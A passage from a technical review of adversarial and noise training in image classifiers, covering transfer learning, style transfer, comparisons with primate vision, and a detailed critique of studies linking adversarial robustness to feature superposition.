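| Caltech-101 | 90.0 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 95.7 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.9 | 85.2 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| Cars | 44.5 | 51.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| DTD (textures) | 70.3 | 70.4 | 76.1 | 77.1 |
| Flowers | 91.8 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Food | 65.7 | 69.3 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
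| Pets | 91.9 | 92.1 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.0 | 58.8 | 63.9 | 65.0 |

With frozen networks, the median gain was about 2.7 points, but there was almost no gain on textures, flowers and pets. Fine-tuning reduced the average gain to about 0.75 points and left no clear advantage on aircraft, cars, flowers or pets. Robust networks also had an extra setting to tune, ε, which ordinary networks lack. Salman and colleagues used separate runs to choose ε and to measure the result, which guards against lucky runs, but I would still not read much into gains of half a point.

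The two very large gains, 14 and 21 points, are on the datasets with the smallest images. The best ε for these datasets, 3.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100, was also about ten times larger than for the others.

Salman and colleagues suggest that image resolution explains the difference in budgets. Before transfer, they enlarged all images to ImageNet's size. Enlarging a 32×32 image to 224×224 turns each pixel into 49, which makes any change to the image about seven times as large in L2 norm. An attack budget of 3.0 at the larger size therefore corresponds to about 0.43 at the original size. Images that are sharp at full size can differ in finer details, which a network trained with a large ε may have learned to ignore. To test this explanation, they shrank the images of all 12 datasets to 32×32 and enlarged them again. The relation between ε and accuracy then looked almost the same for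 every dataset as for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

This also suggests a simple reason for the largest gains. An enlarged CIFAR image has no fine detail, and ordinary ImageNet networks rely on fine detail more than robust ones do. Noise training also reduces this reliance, so it might give some of the same benefit. But the main comparison included no noise-trained networks, so it doesn't show whether the gains required adversarial training.

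Robustness and ImageNet accuracy seem to improve transfer separately. With ε fixed at 3, Salman and colleagues trained six architectures and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better to CIFAR-10. One robust network with 56.8% ImageNet accuracy reached 97.3% on CIFAR-10, close to the 97.5% reached by an ordinary network with 77.3% ImageNet accuracy. As networks got wider, robust ones transferred better, while ordinary ones stopped improving or got worse.

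The best robust network was also a better starting point than the ordinary one on each of three tasks that involved finding and outlining objects in photographs, though on one task it was chosen from twelve robust networks. Utrera and co-workers reached similar conclusions about transfer in a concurrent study. For their main experiments in 2020, Salman and colleagues trained only ResNets and wider variants, so their results don't show whether newer designs such as vision transformers gain as much.

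### Style transfer

Style transfer repaints one picture in the style of another by matching activations in a network. It works well with VGG, an older network, but fails with ordinary ResNets. Reiichiro Nakano showed in another of the *Distill* comments that it works with an adversarially trained ResNet.

VGG's success at style transfer was puzzling, since its predictions are hardly more robust than a ResNet's. Engstrom and colleagues therefore measured the robustness of individual layers. They divided the largest change a small perturbation can cause in a layer's output by the typical distance between the layer's outputs for two images. By this measure, the first few layers of VGG, which style transfer normally uses, were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet. When they used one layer at a time, VGG worked only with its early layers, while the robust ResNet gave some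 result even with its last. The comparison covers only a handful of networks, and they judged the pictures by eye, but it suggests that robust layers are useful for style transfer however they became robust.

### Comparisons with human and animal vision

Metamers are inputs that differ physically but that a system treats as equivalent. If a network and a person ignore the same things, the network's metamers should look alike to the person. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to artificial networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. According to a summary by Tausani and colleagues, adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise. The summary covers only ordinary and adversarial training, so it doesn't show the effect of noise.

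A study of natural movies compared L2 PGD directly with noise. Each frame of a movie is a point in pixel space, and the movie traces a path that usually bends sharply from frame to frame. Earlier experiments by Hénaff and co-workers found that human perception and neurons in macaque primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical area to process visual input) both straighten these paths. On a straight path, the next frame's representation is easy to predict by continuing in the same direction.

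Toosi and Issa (2023), in *Brain-Like Representational Straightening of Natural Movies in Robust Feedforward Neural Networks*, measured the angle between successive steps along the path:

$$\cos c_t=\frac{d_t\cdot d_{t+1}}{\|d_t\|_2\,\|d_{t+1}\|_2},\qquad d_t=r_t-r_{t-1}$$

where c_t is the angle, r_t is the representation of frame t and d_t is the step that leads to it. An angle of zero means that the path continues straight ahead. They used 11 short movies and ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, none of which had seen a movie. The noise-trained networks were the base classifiers that Cohen and colleagues had trained for smoothing. The table shows how much the networks changed the angle relative to the pixels, averaged here over the published figures for each movie. Negative values mean straighter paths.

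| Training | Clean accuracy on ImageNet | Change in angle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.4% | +4.4° |
| L2 PGD, ε = 3 | 58.5% | −16.0° |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.25 | 39.4% | −7.6° |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 23.8% | −13.5° |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 1.0 | 10.6% | −19.9° |

The L2 network and the three noise-trained networks all gave straighter paths than the ordinary network on all 11 movies. Heavy data augmentation and training without labels did not straighten the paths on average, so not every change to the training has this effect.

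Toosi and Issa also interpolated between the representations of a movie's first and last frames, then inverted the results into images. With both kinds of robust training, these images resembled the real intermediate frames more closely than they did with ordinary training.

Networks trained either way also predicted recorded V1 activity better than non-robust networks of the same architecture. The layers that predicted V1 best straightened the movies by about 10°, close to the value measured in macaques. Among the noise-trained networks, σ = 0.5 gave the best predictions. The robust networks' advantage shrank in higher visual areas, possibly because those areas are more closely tied to object recognition, which these networks are worse at.

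Noise alone was therefore enough to produce straighter paths and a better match with V1, but it lowered clean accuracy much more. Accuracy was probably low because these networks had trained only on noisy images and were tested on clean ones. A straight path alone isn't a sign of a useful representation, since the network that straightened movies most got nearly 90% of ImageNet images wrong. A fairer comparison would match the networks on clean accuracy, for example by adding noise to only half of the training images.

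The two methods may also straighten movies for different reasons. Noise-trained networks tended to straighten movies slightly more when the frames were closer together in pixel space. Adversarially trained networks showed either no such relation or the opposite one. Robustness doesn't guarantee straightening. A ResNet-50 with a first stage modelled on V1 resists some attacks but straightened the movies only in that first stage. Toosi and Issa didn't test a network trained with both L2 PGD and noise, so their results don't show whether the two effects would add up.

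## Experiments on how many features a network stores and how they overlap

A layer can store more features than it has dimensions if the features share directions. Researchers call this superposition, and they call the resulting crosstalk between features interference. Attackers can exploit interference, so one might expect adversarial training to reduce superposition. Two studies of toy models found that it does, but a study of image classifiers found that it can also increase the number of features in use. These studies measured different things, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

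### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Each input x has one number per feature. A weight matrix W compresses x into a shorter hidden vector h = Wx, and the network reconstructs the input as

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b)$$

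Column wᵢ of W is the direction that stores feature i. Before the bias b and the ReLU, the network's reading of feature i is

$$w_i\cdot h=\|w_i\|_2^2\,x_i+\sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j$$

The first term is the feature itself, because the direction of a well-learned feature has a length of about 1. The sum is the interference from the other features present.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of different importance and two dimensions. How many features it stored, and how it arranged them, depended on sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero in a given input. With dense features, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five in a pentagon.

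The pentagon shows how a network can tolerate interference. Neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31 (the cosine of 72°), and the others by −0.81. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two small positive ones. The bias also lowers the correct reading to 0.69, but the network can restore it to 1 by making all the directions about 20% longer and adjusting the bias. The scheme fails when several features are present at once, so it is useful only if that rarely happens.

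Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. They also reported preliminary evidence of a link to adversarial examples. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), still describes superposition as a proposed explanation for adversarial vulnerability.

### How an attacker adds up small overlaps

The bias can filter out interference because ordinary inputs contain few features at a time. An attacker can change all of them slightly, choosing each sign so that the effects add up. With an L2 budget ε, the largest change in the reading of feature i is

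$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)\,\delta_j=\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

Suppose a network stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, with directions of length 1 spread evenly. The squared overlaps in the formula then add up to 5. The feature itself contributes 1 and the other 99 contribute 4, so a typical overlap is about 0.2. If an attacker does not change feature i but changes each of the others by 0.1ε, each change shifts the reading of feature i by about 0.02ε, and the shifts add up to 2ε. If the features were perpendicular, the same attack would have no effect on feature i. A random perturbation of the same length typically shifts the reading by 0.2ε, because most of the contributions cancel.

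If each feature is present in 10% of inputs, with a value between 0 and 1, a typical input has a length of about 1.8. An attack with a tenth of that length can shift the reading of an absent feature by about 0.36, while present features have an average value of 0.5. A bias large enough to suppress the attack would also suppress many features that are present.

### Adversarial training in the toy model

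Gorton and Lewis used this toy model with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks at different sparsities and measured superposition as features per dimension:

$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{20}$$

The numerator is the sum of all squared weights, which roughly equals the number of stored features because each contributes about 1. A ratio above 1 means the network stores more features than it has dimensions, and a ratio of 5 means it stores all 100.

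The paper's main attack adds a little noise to counter gradient masking, then takes one L2 gradient step with a budget of 10% of the input's L2 norm. The paper doesn't give the noise's distribution or size, so it may not be Gaussian, and doesn't test it as a training method.

Sparser features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. Under a different attack, which Elhage and colleagues designed to target one output at a time, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. The main exception was a dip in vulnerability where the features formed opposite pairs. There, each feature overlaps with only one other, so the attacker has few overlaps to add up.

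Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should work against their result, because inputs with fewer features activate fewer ReLUs for the attacker to use. To test cause and effect in the opposite direction, they trained new networks for 150,000 steps with equal weight on the clean and attacked losses. At a given sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable.

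In a detailed comparison of one robust and one ordinary network, the mean interference between different features was about half as large in the robust network. This may be because the robust network stores fewer features, rather than because the remaining ones overlap less. If the mean covers every pair, including those with features the network no longer stores, dropping 29 of the 100 features at random would halve it without changing any other overlap.

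Two other observations suggest that the number of features only partly explains a network's robustness. The robust networks withstood attacks better than expected from their level of superposition, and the geometric patterns their features formed closely resembled those in the ordinary networks. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others with the same number of features per dimension.

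Superposition has also been proposed as a possible explanation for why robust networks lose clean accuracy, since storing fewer features reduces a network's capacity, and it might explain why the individual neurons of robust networks are easier to interpret. The toy model can't test either idea for image classifiers, because it has no classes to predict and the attacker changes the features directly instead of the pixels.

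### Sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18

Nobody knows the true features of an image network, so researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that encodes a layer's activations as a few entries from a large dictionary, then reconstructs the activations from those entries. Each entry has its own direction in activation space and ideally corresponds to one feature.

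Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18 networks that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They trained autoencoders on each of the four main stages. Each autoencoder had a dictionary eight times as wide as the layer and could use 8, 16 or 32 entries at a time. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders consistently reconstructed the more robust networks better. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition, because a layer with fewer features in total, and fewer active at once, should be easier to reconstruct.

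The paper calls the network a ResNet-18 but gives the widths of its four stages as 256 to 2,048 units, which are the widths of a ResNet-50. The last stage of a ResNet-18 has 512 units, so either the name or the widths are wrong. This matters for any estimate of features per dimension, but not for the comparison between budgets if all four networks had the same architecture.

A larger problem is that reconstruction error can fall without a change in superposition. If all the units in a layer rise and fall together, one dictionary entry can reconstruct the whole layer, whether or not the network had any superposition. Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to fine detail, which could make their activations more predictable in this way. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations, which removes differences in scale but not correlations between units. They say they have no hypothesis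 for how the error could fall without a change in superposition, but correlated activations are one possibility.

They also counted how many entries were active on clean and attacked images, using 100,000 images for each condition.

| Part of the network | Clean | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
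| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

PGD nearly tripled the number of active entries in the last stage, as expected if attacks work by activating many interfering features. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations might also use more entries for any unfamiliar input. Adding random noise of the same length to the images would have tested this.

### A feature count based on entropy

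Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders to count features. They add up the activation of each dictionary entry over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries, which gives entry i a share pᵢ. The effective number of features F is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and the superposition measure ψ divides it by the number of neurons N:

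$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad \psi=\frac{F}{N}$$

Four entries with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one entry has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. For a layer with two neurons, ψ would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the same features without interference.

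They checked the method on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five neurons. The autoencoders' counts correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed directly from the models' weights. In other tests, the count depended on the autoencoder's settings. With weak pressure towards sparsity, it kept rising as the dictionary grew, because the autoencoder split single features into several entries. They therefore recommend using F for comparisons under identical settings, not as an absolute count.

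#### Both increases and decreases

Bereska and colleagues applied this count to adversarially trained networks of many sizes, from single-layer networks to ResNet-18. The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a harder dataset of clothing images) and CIFAR-10, some with only two, three or five of the ten classes.

Adversarial training raised the number of features to as much as twice that of an ordinary network when there were two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% when there were ten. Using Fashion-MNIST instead of MNIST shifted the results towards lower counts, and using wider networks shifted them towards higher counts. On MNIST, single-layer networks with only eight hidden units or filters lost features on every task, while the widest, with 512 units or 64 filters, gained features even with all ten classes.

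In what is called the abundance regime, the task is easy and the network is large, so it has room for extra features that help it resist attacks. In the scarcity regime, the task is hard or the network has little capacity, so it loses some features. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, feature counts fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. At a quarter of the usual width, the increase in the deep layers disappeared.

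The pattern has exceptions. With three classes, a moderate attack sometimes raised the feature count, and a stronger one lowered it below the starting point. Some small networks also had fewer features with two classes than with three. Bereska and colleagues don't explain either result. They also note that if robust networks were easier to interpret only because they had fewer features, adversarial training should have lowered the count in every case.

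#### The attack norm and the autoencoder's penalty

Bereska and colleagues don't name the norm, but it was almost certainly L∞. Their MNIST budgets go up to 0.3, with 40 steps of 0.01, and their CIFAR-10 attacks take steps of 2/255. These are typical settings for L∞ attacks, and the paper cites Mądry and colleagues for the method. On a 784-pixel MNIST image, an L∞ budget of 0.3 allows a perturbation with an L2 length of up to 8.4, while an L2 budget of 0.3, spread evenly, would change each pixel by only about 0.011.

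The choice of norm doesn't obviously explain the increases. In the toy example with 100 features, superposition increases the largest possible shift in one reading from ε to about 2.2ε under L2, and to about 21ε under L∞, where the attacker can change every feature by the full ε. If the same holds in image networks, L∞ training should discourage interference more strongly than L2 training.

Larger activations might explain some of the increases. The autoencoders minimise squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, which is a fixed multiple of total activation. If adversarial training doubled the size of a layer's activations, the squared error would grow fourfold but the penalty would only double. This would have the same effect as halving the multiple, and a weaker penalty can raise the count. Gorton and Lewis avoided this problem by standardising the activations, but Bereska and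 colleagues don't list this step among their settings.

F can also rise when the number of features and their directions stay the same. If the shares in the earlier example went from 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% to 25% each, F would rise from 2.6 to 4. Adversarial training might raise F this way by weakening a few dominant features. An increase in F therefore shows that a layer spreads its activity over more dictionary entries, but not that those entries overlap more.

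### The experiment that dropped 70 features

Elimadi looked for the cause of the reduction in the toy model, again with 100 features, 20 hidden units and a one-step L2 attack after a little noise. In the first experiment, all features had the same distribution. A feature counted as dropped if its column in W was shorter than 0.01. At four sparsities from 78% to 90%, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones. The experiment left out sparsities of 98% and above, where both kinds of network kept every feature.

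The second experiment multiplied 30 features by 6, to represent robust features, and the other 70 by 0.2, to represent non-robust ones. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsities, while the ordinary network dropped none at 88% and 90% sparsity. If every stored feature had a length of 1, adversarial training would have reduced superposition from 5 features per dimension to 1.5.

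#### How the budget compares with the features

The attack budget is 10% of the average input length, and the 30 large features account for nearly all of that length. In Elimadi's data code, each feature starts as a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and becomes zero unless it exceeds the sparsity S. The code then multiplies each present feature, whose value is between S and 1, by 6 or 0.2. The values in the table follow from this procedure by arithmetic.

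| Sparsity | Attack budget ε | Largest value of a small feature | Typical combined length of all small features in an input | Smallest value of a large feature when present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 1.36 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 1.30 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 4.8 |
| 88% | 1.04 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 0.94 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 5.4 |

The budget is about five to seven times the largest value a small feature can have. An attacker could erase every small feature in a typical input without using the whole budget, but could not erase even one large feature.

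This nearly guarantees the result. A network that reconstructs a single feature drops it if the feature's size is below ε. Elimadi's training gives half its weight to the clean loss, which lowers the cut-off for dropping a feature completely to ε/2, or at least 0.47 here. All 70 small features are well below that, and all 30 large ones are well above ε. The small features also contribute only about 0.3% of an input's average squared length, so dropping them barely raises the clean loss.

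The experiment confirms that adversarial training can remove features completely, even in a network that shares dimensions between them. But it doesn't show what training does to features close to the budget, which may be the more relevant case for real images. Repeating it with the small features scaled by 0.5, 1 and 2 would show whether they disappear at a sharp cut-off and whether interference moves that cut-off.

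The first experiment also weakens Elimadi's explanation that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing a distinct class of non-robust features. All the features had the same distribution, with values of at least 0.78 when present, and the attack budget was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Adversarial training still dropped some of them, so competition for space must play a part even when no feature is more fragile than the others.

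#### Features or hidden units?

Elimadi also reports that the features the network dropped had more harmful interference than the ones it kept. The formula for this uses WWᵀ, where W has 20 rows and 100 columns, so the product is a 20×20 matrix comparing hidden units. Comparing features would require WᵀW, which is 100×100. The analysis averages over kept and dropped features, which is impossible with only 20 rows, so the formula may be a misprint and the code may use the correct matrix.

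Even with the correct matrix, the result would be hard to interpret. Elimadi normalises W before computing the overlaps. If this scales every column to length 1, a dropped feature counts as much as a stored one, even though its direction comes from the remnant of a column, less than 0.01 long.

The kept features had a total interference close to −1, which Elimadi takes as a sign that they form opposite pairs. But the total is −1 for any set of length-1 directions that add up to zero. In the pentagon, each feature's overlaps are 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81, which add up to −1 even though no two features are opposite. Showing that features form pairs would require the individual overlaps.

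### Attacks that work through interference

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first released in October 2025, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested whether attacks exploit interference. They built a task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because the labeling rule is known, they could check that an attack changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

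If W_e is the matrix that compresses the input and w_a and w_b are the directions that the network uses to read classes a and b, the best L2 attack from a to b is

$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^\top(w_b-w_a)$$

When directions overlap, this attack also changes the evidence for unrelated classes. Perturbations found by L2 PGD had an average cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 with the formula's prediction. However, the formula gives the steepest direction in a linear network with or without superposition, so PGD should find a similar direction in either case.

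Removing the compression is a better test of whether superposition matters. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. Increasing the number of classes per dimension from 1 to 4 lowered robust accuracy from 98.7% to 11.1% with two dimensions, and from 92.0% to 33.5% with five. More classes also make the task harder, because the two classes with the most evidence tend to have more similar amounts of it, so some of the drop may be unrelated to overlap.

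The task also suggests one possible reason adversarial examples transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes occurred independently, separately trained networks arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data led to nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 under L∞ attacks with a budget of 2/255. Overlap is the average absolute cosine between the directions for different classes. The match with interference is the correlation between an attack's actual effects on other classes and the effects predicted from the overlaps. The last column is calculated from the others.

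| Width of the narrow layer | Overlap | Match with interference | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust as a share of clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% |

With a narrow layer, the attacks closely followed the pattern of interference between classes. Widening the layer reduced the overlap between class directions by a factor of five, but robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, and the share of correctly classified images that withstood the attack fell. The attacks succeeded about as often when there was little interference between classes. The measurements cover only the class directions at the output, so interference between hidden features in earlier layers could still have contributed to the attacks' success.

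Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. Their study supports interference as one route for attacks, but it doesn't show whether robust training removes that interference, because they didn't train any of these networks adversarially. They leave the effect of adversarial training on feature geometry to future work.

### What could reconcile the results

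The three studies that tested adversarial training differ in almost every respect.

| | Networks | Attack in training | Measure | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Lewis | Toy models | L2, one step | Squared weights per dimension | Decrease |
| Gorton and Lewis | ResNet-18, ImageNet | L2, budgets 0 to 5 | Autoencoder error | Decrease, if error tracks superposition |
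| Bereska and colleagues | Several sizes, small images | Probably L∞, PGD | Entropy of autoencoder activity | Decrease or increase |
| Elimadi | Toy models | L2, one step | Squared weights and dropped features | Decrease |

In the toy models, the number of stored features has little room to increase. The data has a fixed set of 100 features, so a network that already stores them all can only lose some. An image network can learn new features, including ones that ordinary training would not have produced. The abundance regime may depend on the ability to learn new features, in which case the toy results would apply mainly to networks that are short of capacity.

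The two ResNet-18 results could also be compatible. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so ResNet-18 could have too little capacity for ImageNet and plenty to spare for CIFAR-10. If so, adversarial training on ImageNet should add features to the deep layers of a much wider network, or of a network of the usual width trained on only ten ImageNet classes.

The measures also need a direct comparison. One test that needs little compute is to apply the entropy count to the adversarially trained toy models, whose true features and overlaps are known. If the count rose while the squared weights fell, the disagreement would come largely from the measure. For image networks, researchers could train ResNets of several widths with both L2 and L∞ attacks, standardise the activations, and report reconstruction error and entropy for several dictionary sizes. They would also need to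 measure the overlap between the dictionary's directions, since neither reconstruction error nor entropy measures it directly.

### Gaussian noise without an attacker

None of these studies trained a network with Gaussian noise alone, so they can't show whether reducing superposition requires adversarial perturbations. The closest experiment used dropout. Bereska and colleagues found that it lowered the feature count by up to 50% on a synthetic logic task, with the sharpest drops in narrow networks. They suggest that dropout forces the network to encode each feature redundantly across several units, which leaves room for fewer features. Gaussian noise may have a different effect, because it slightly changes every input coordinate, while dropout removes whole hidden units.

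The toy model gives some reason to expect Gaussian noise to discourage superposition too. If we ignore the ReLU, noise adds 25 times as much loss when 100 features are spread evenly over 20 dimensions as when only 20 features are stored at right angles. The ratio is the same for the loss from the worst L2 attack.

But noise may weaken small features instead of removing them. In Elimadi's data at 78% sparsity, Gaussian noise with the same typical length as the attack would have σ of about 0.14. For a single feature that always has the value 0.2, the best response to this noise is to keep about 68% of the feature's strength, whereas the attack removes it. Training the same toy model with noise alone, the attack alone and both together would test this prediction, provided the results include the length of each feature's column and not just how many columns are shorter than 0.01.
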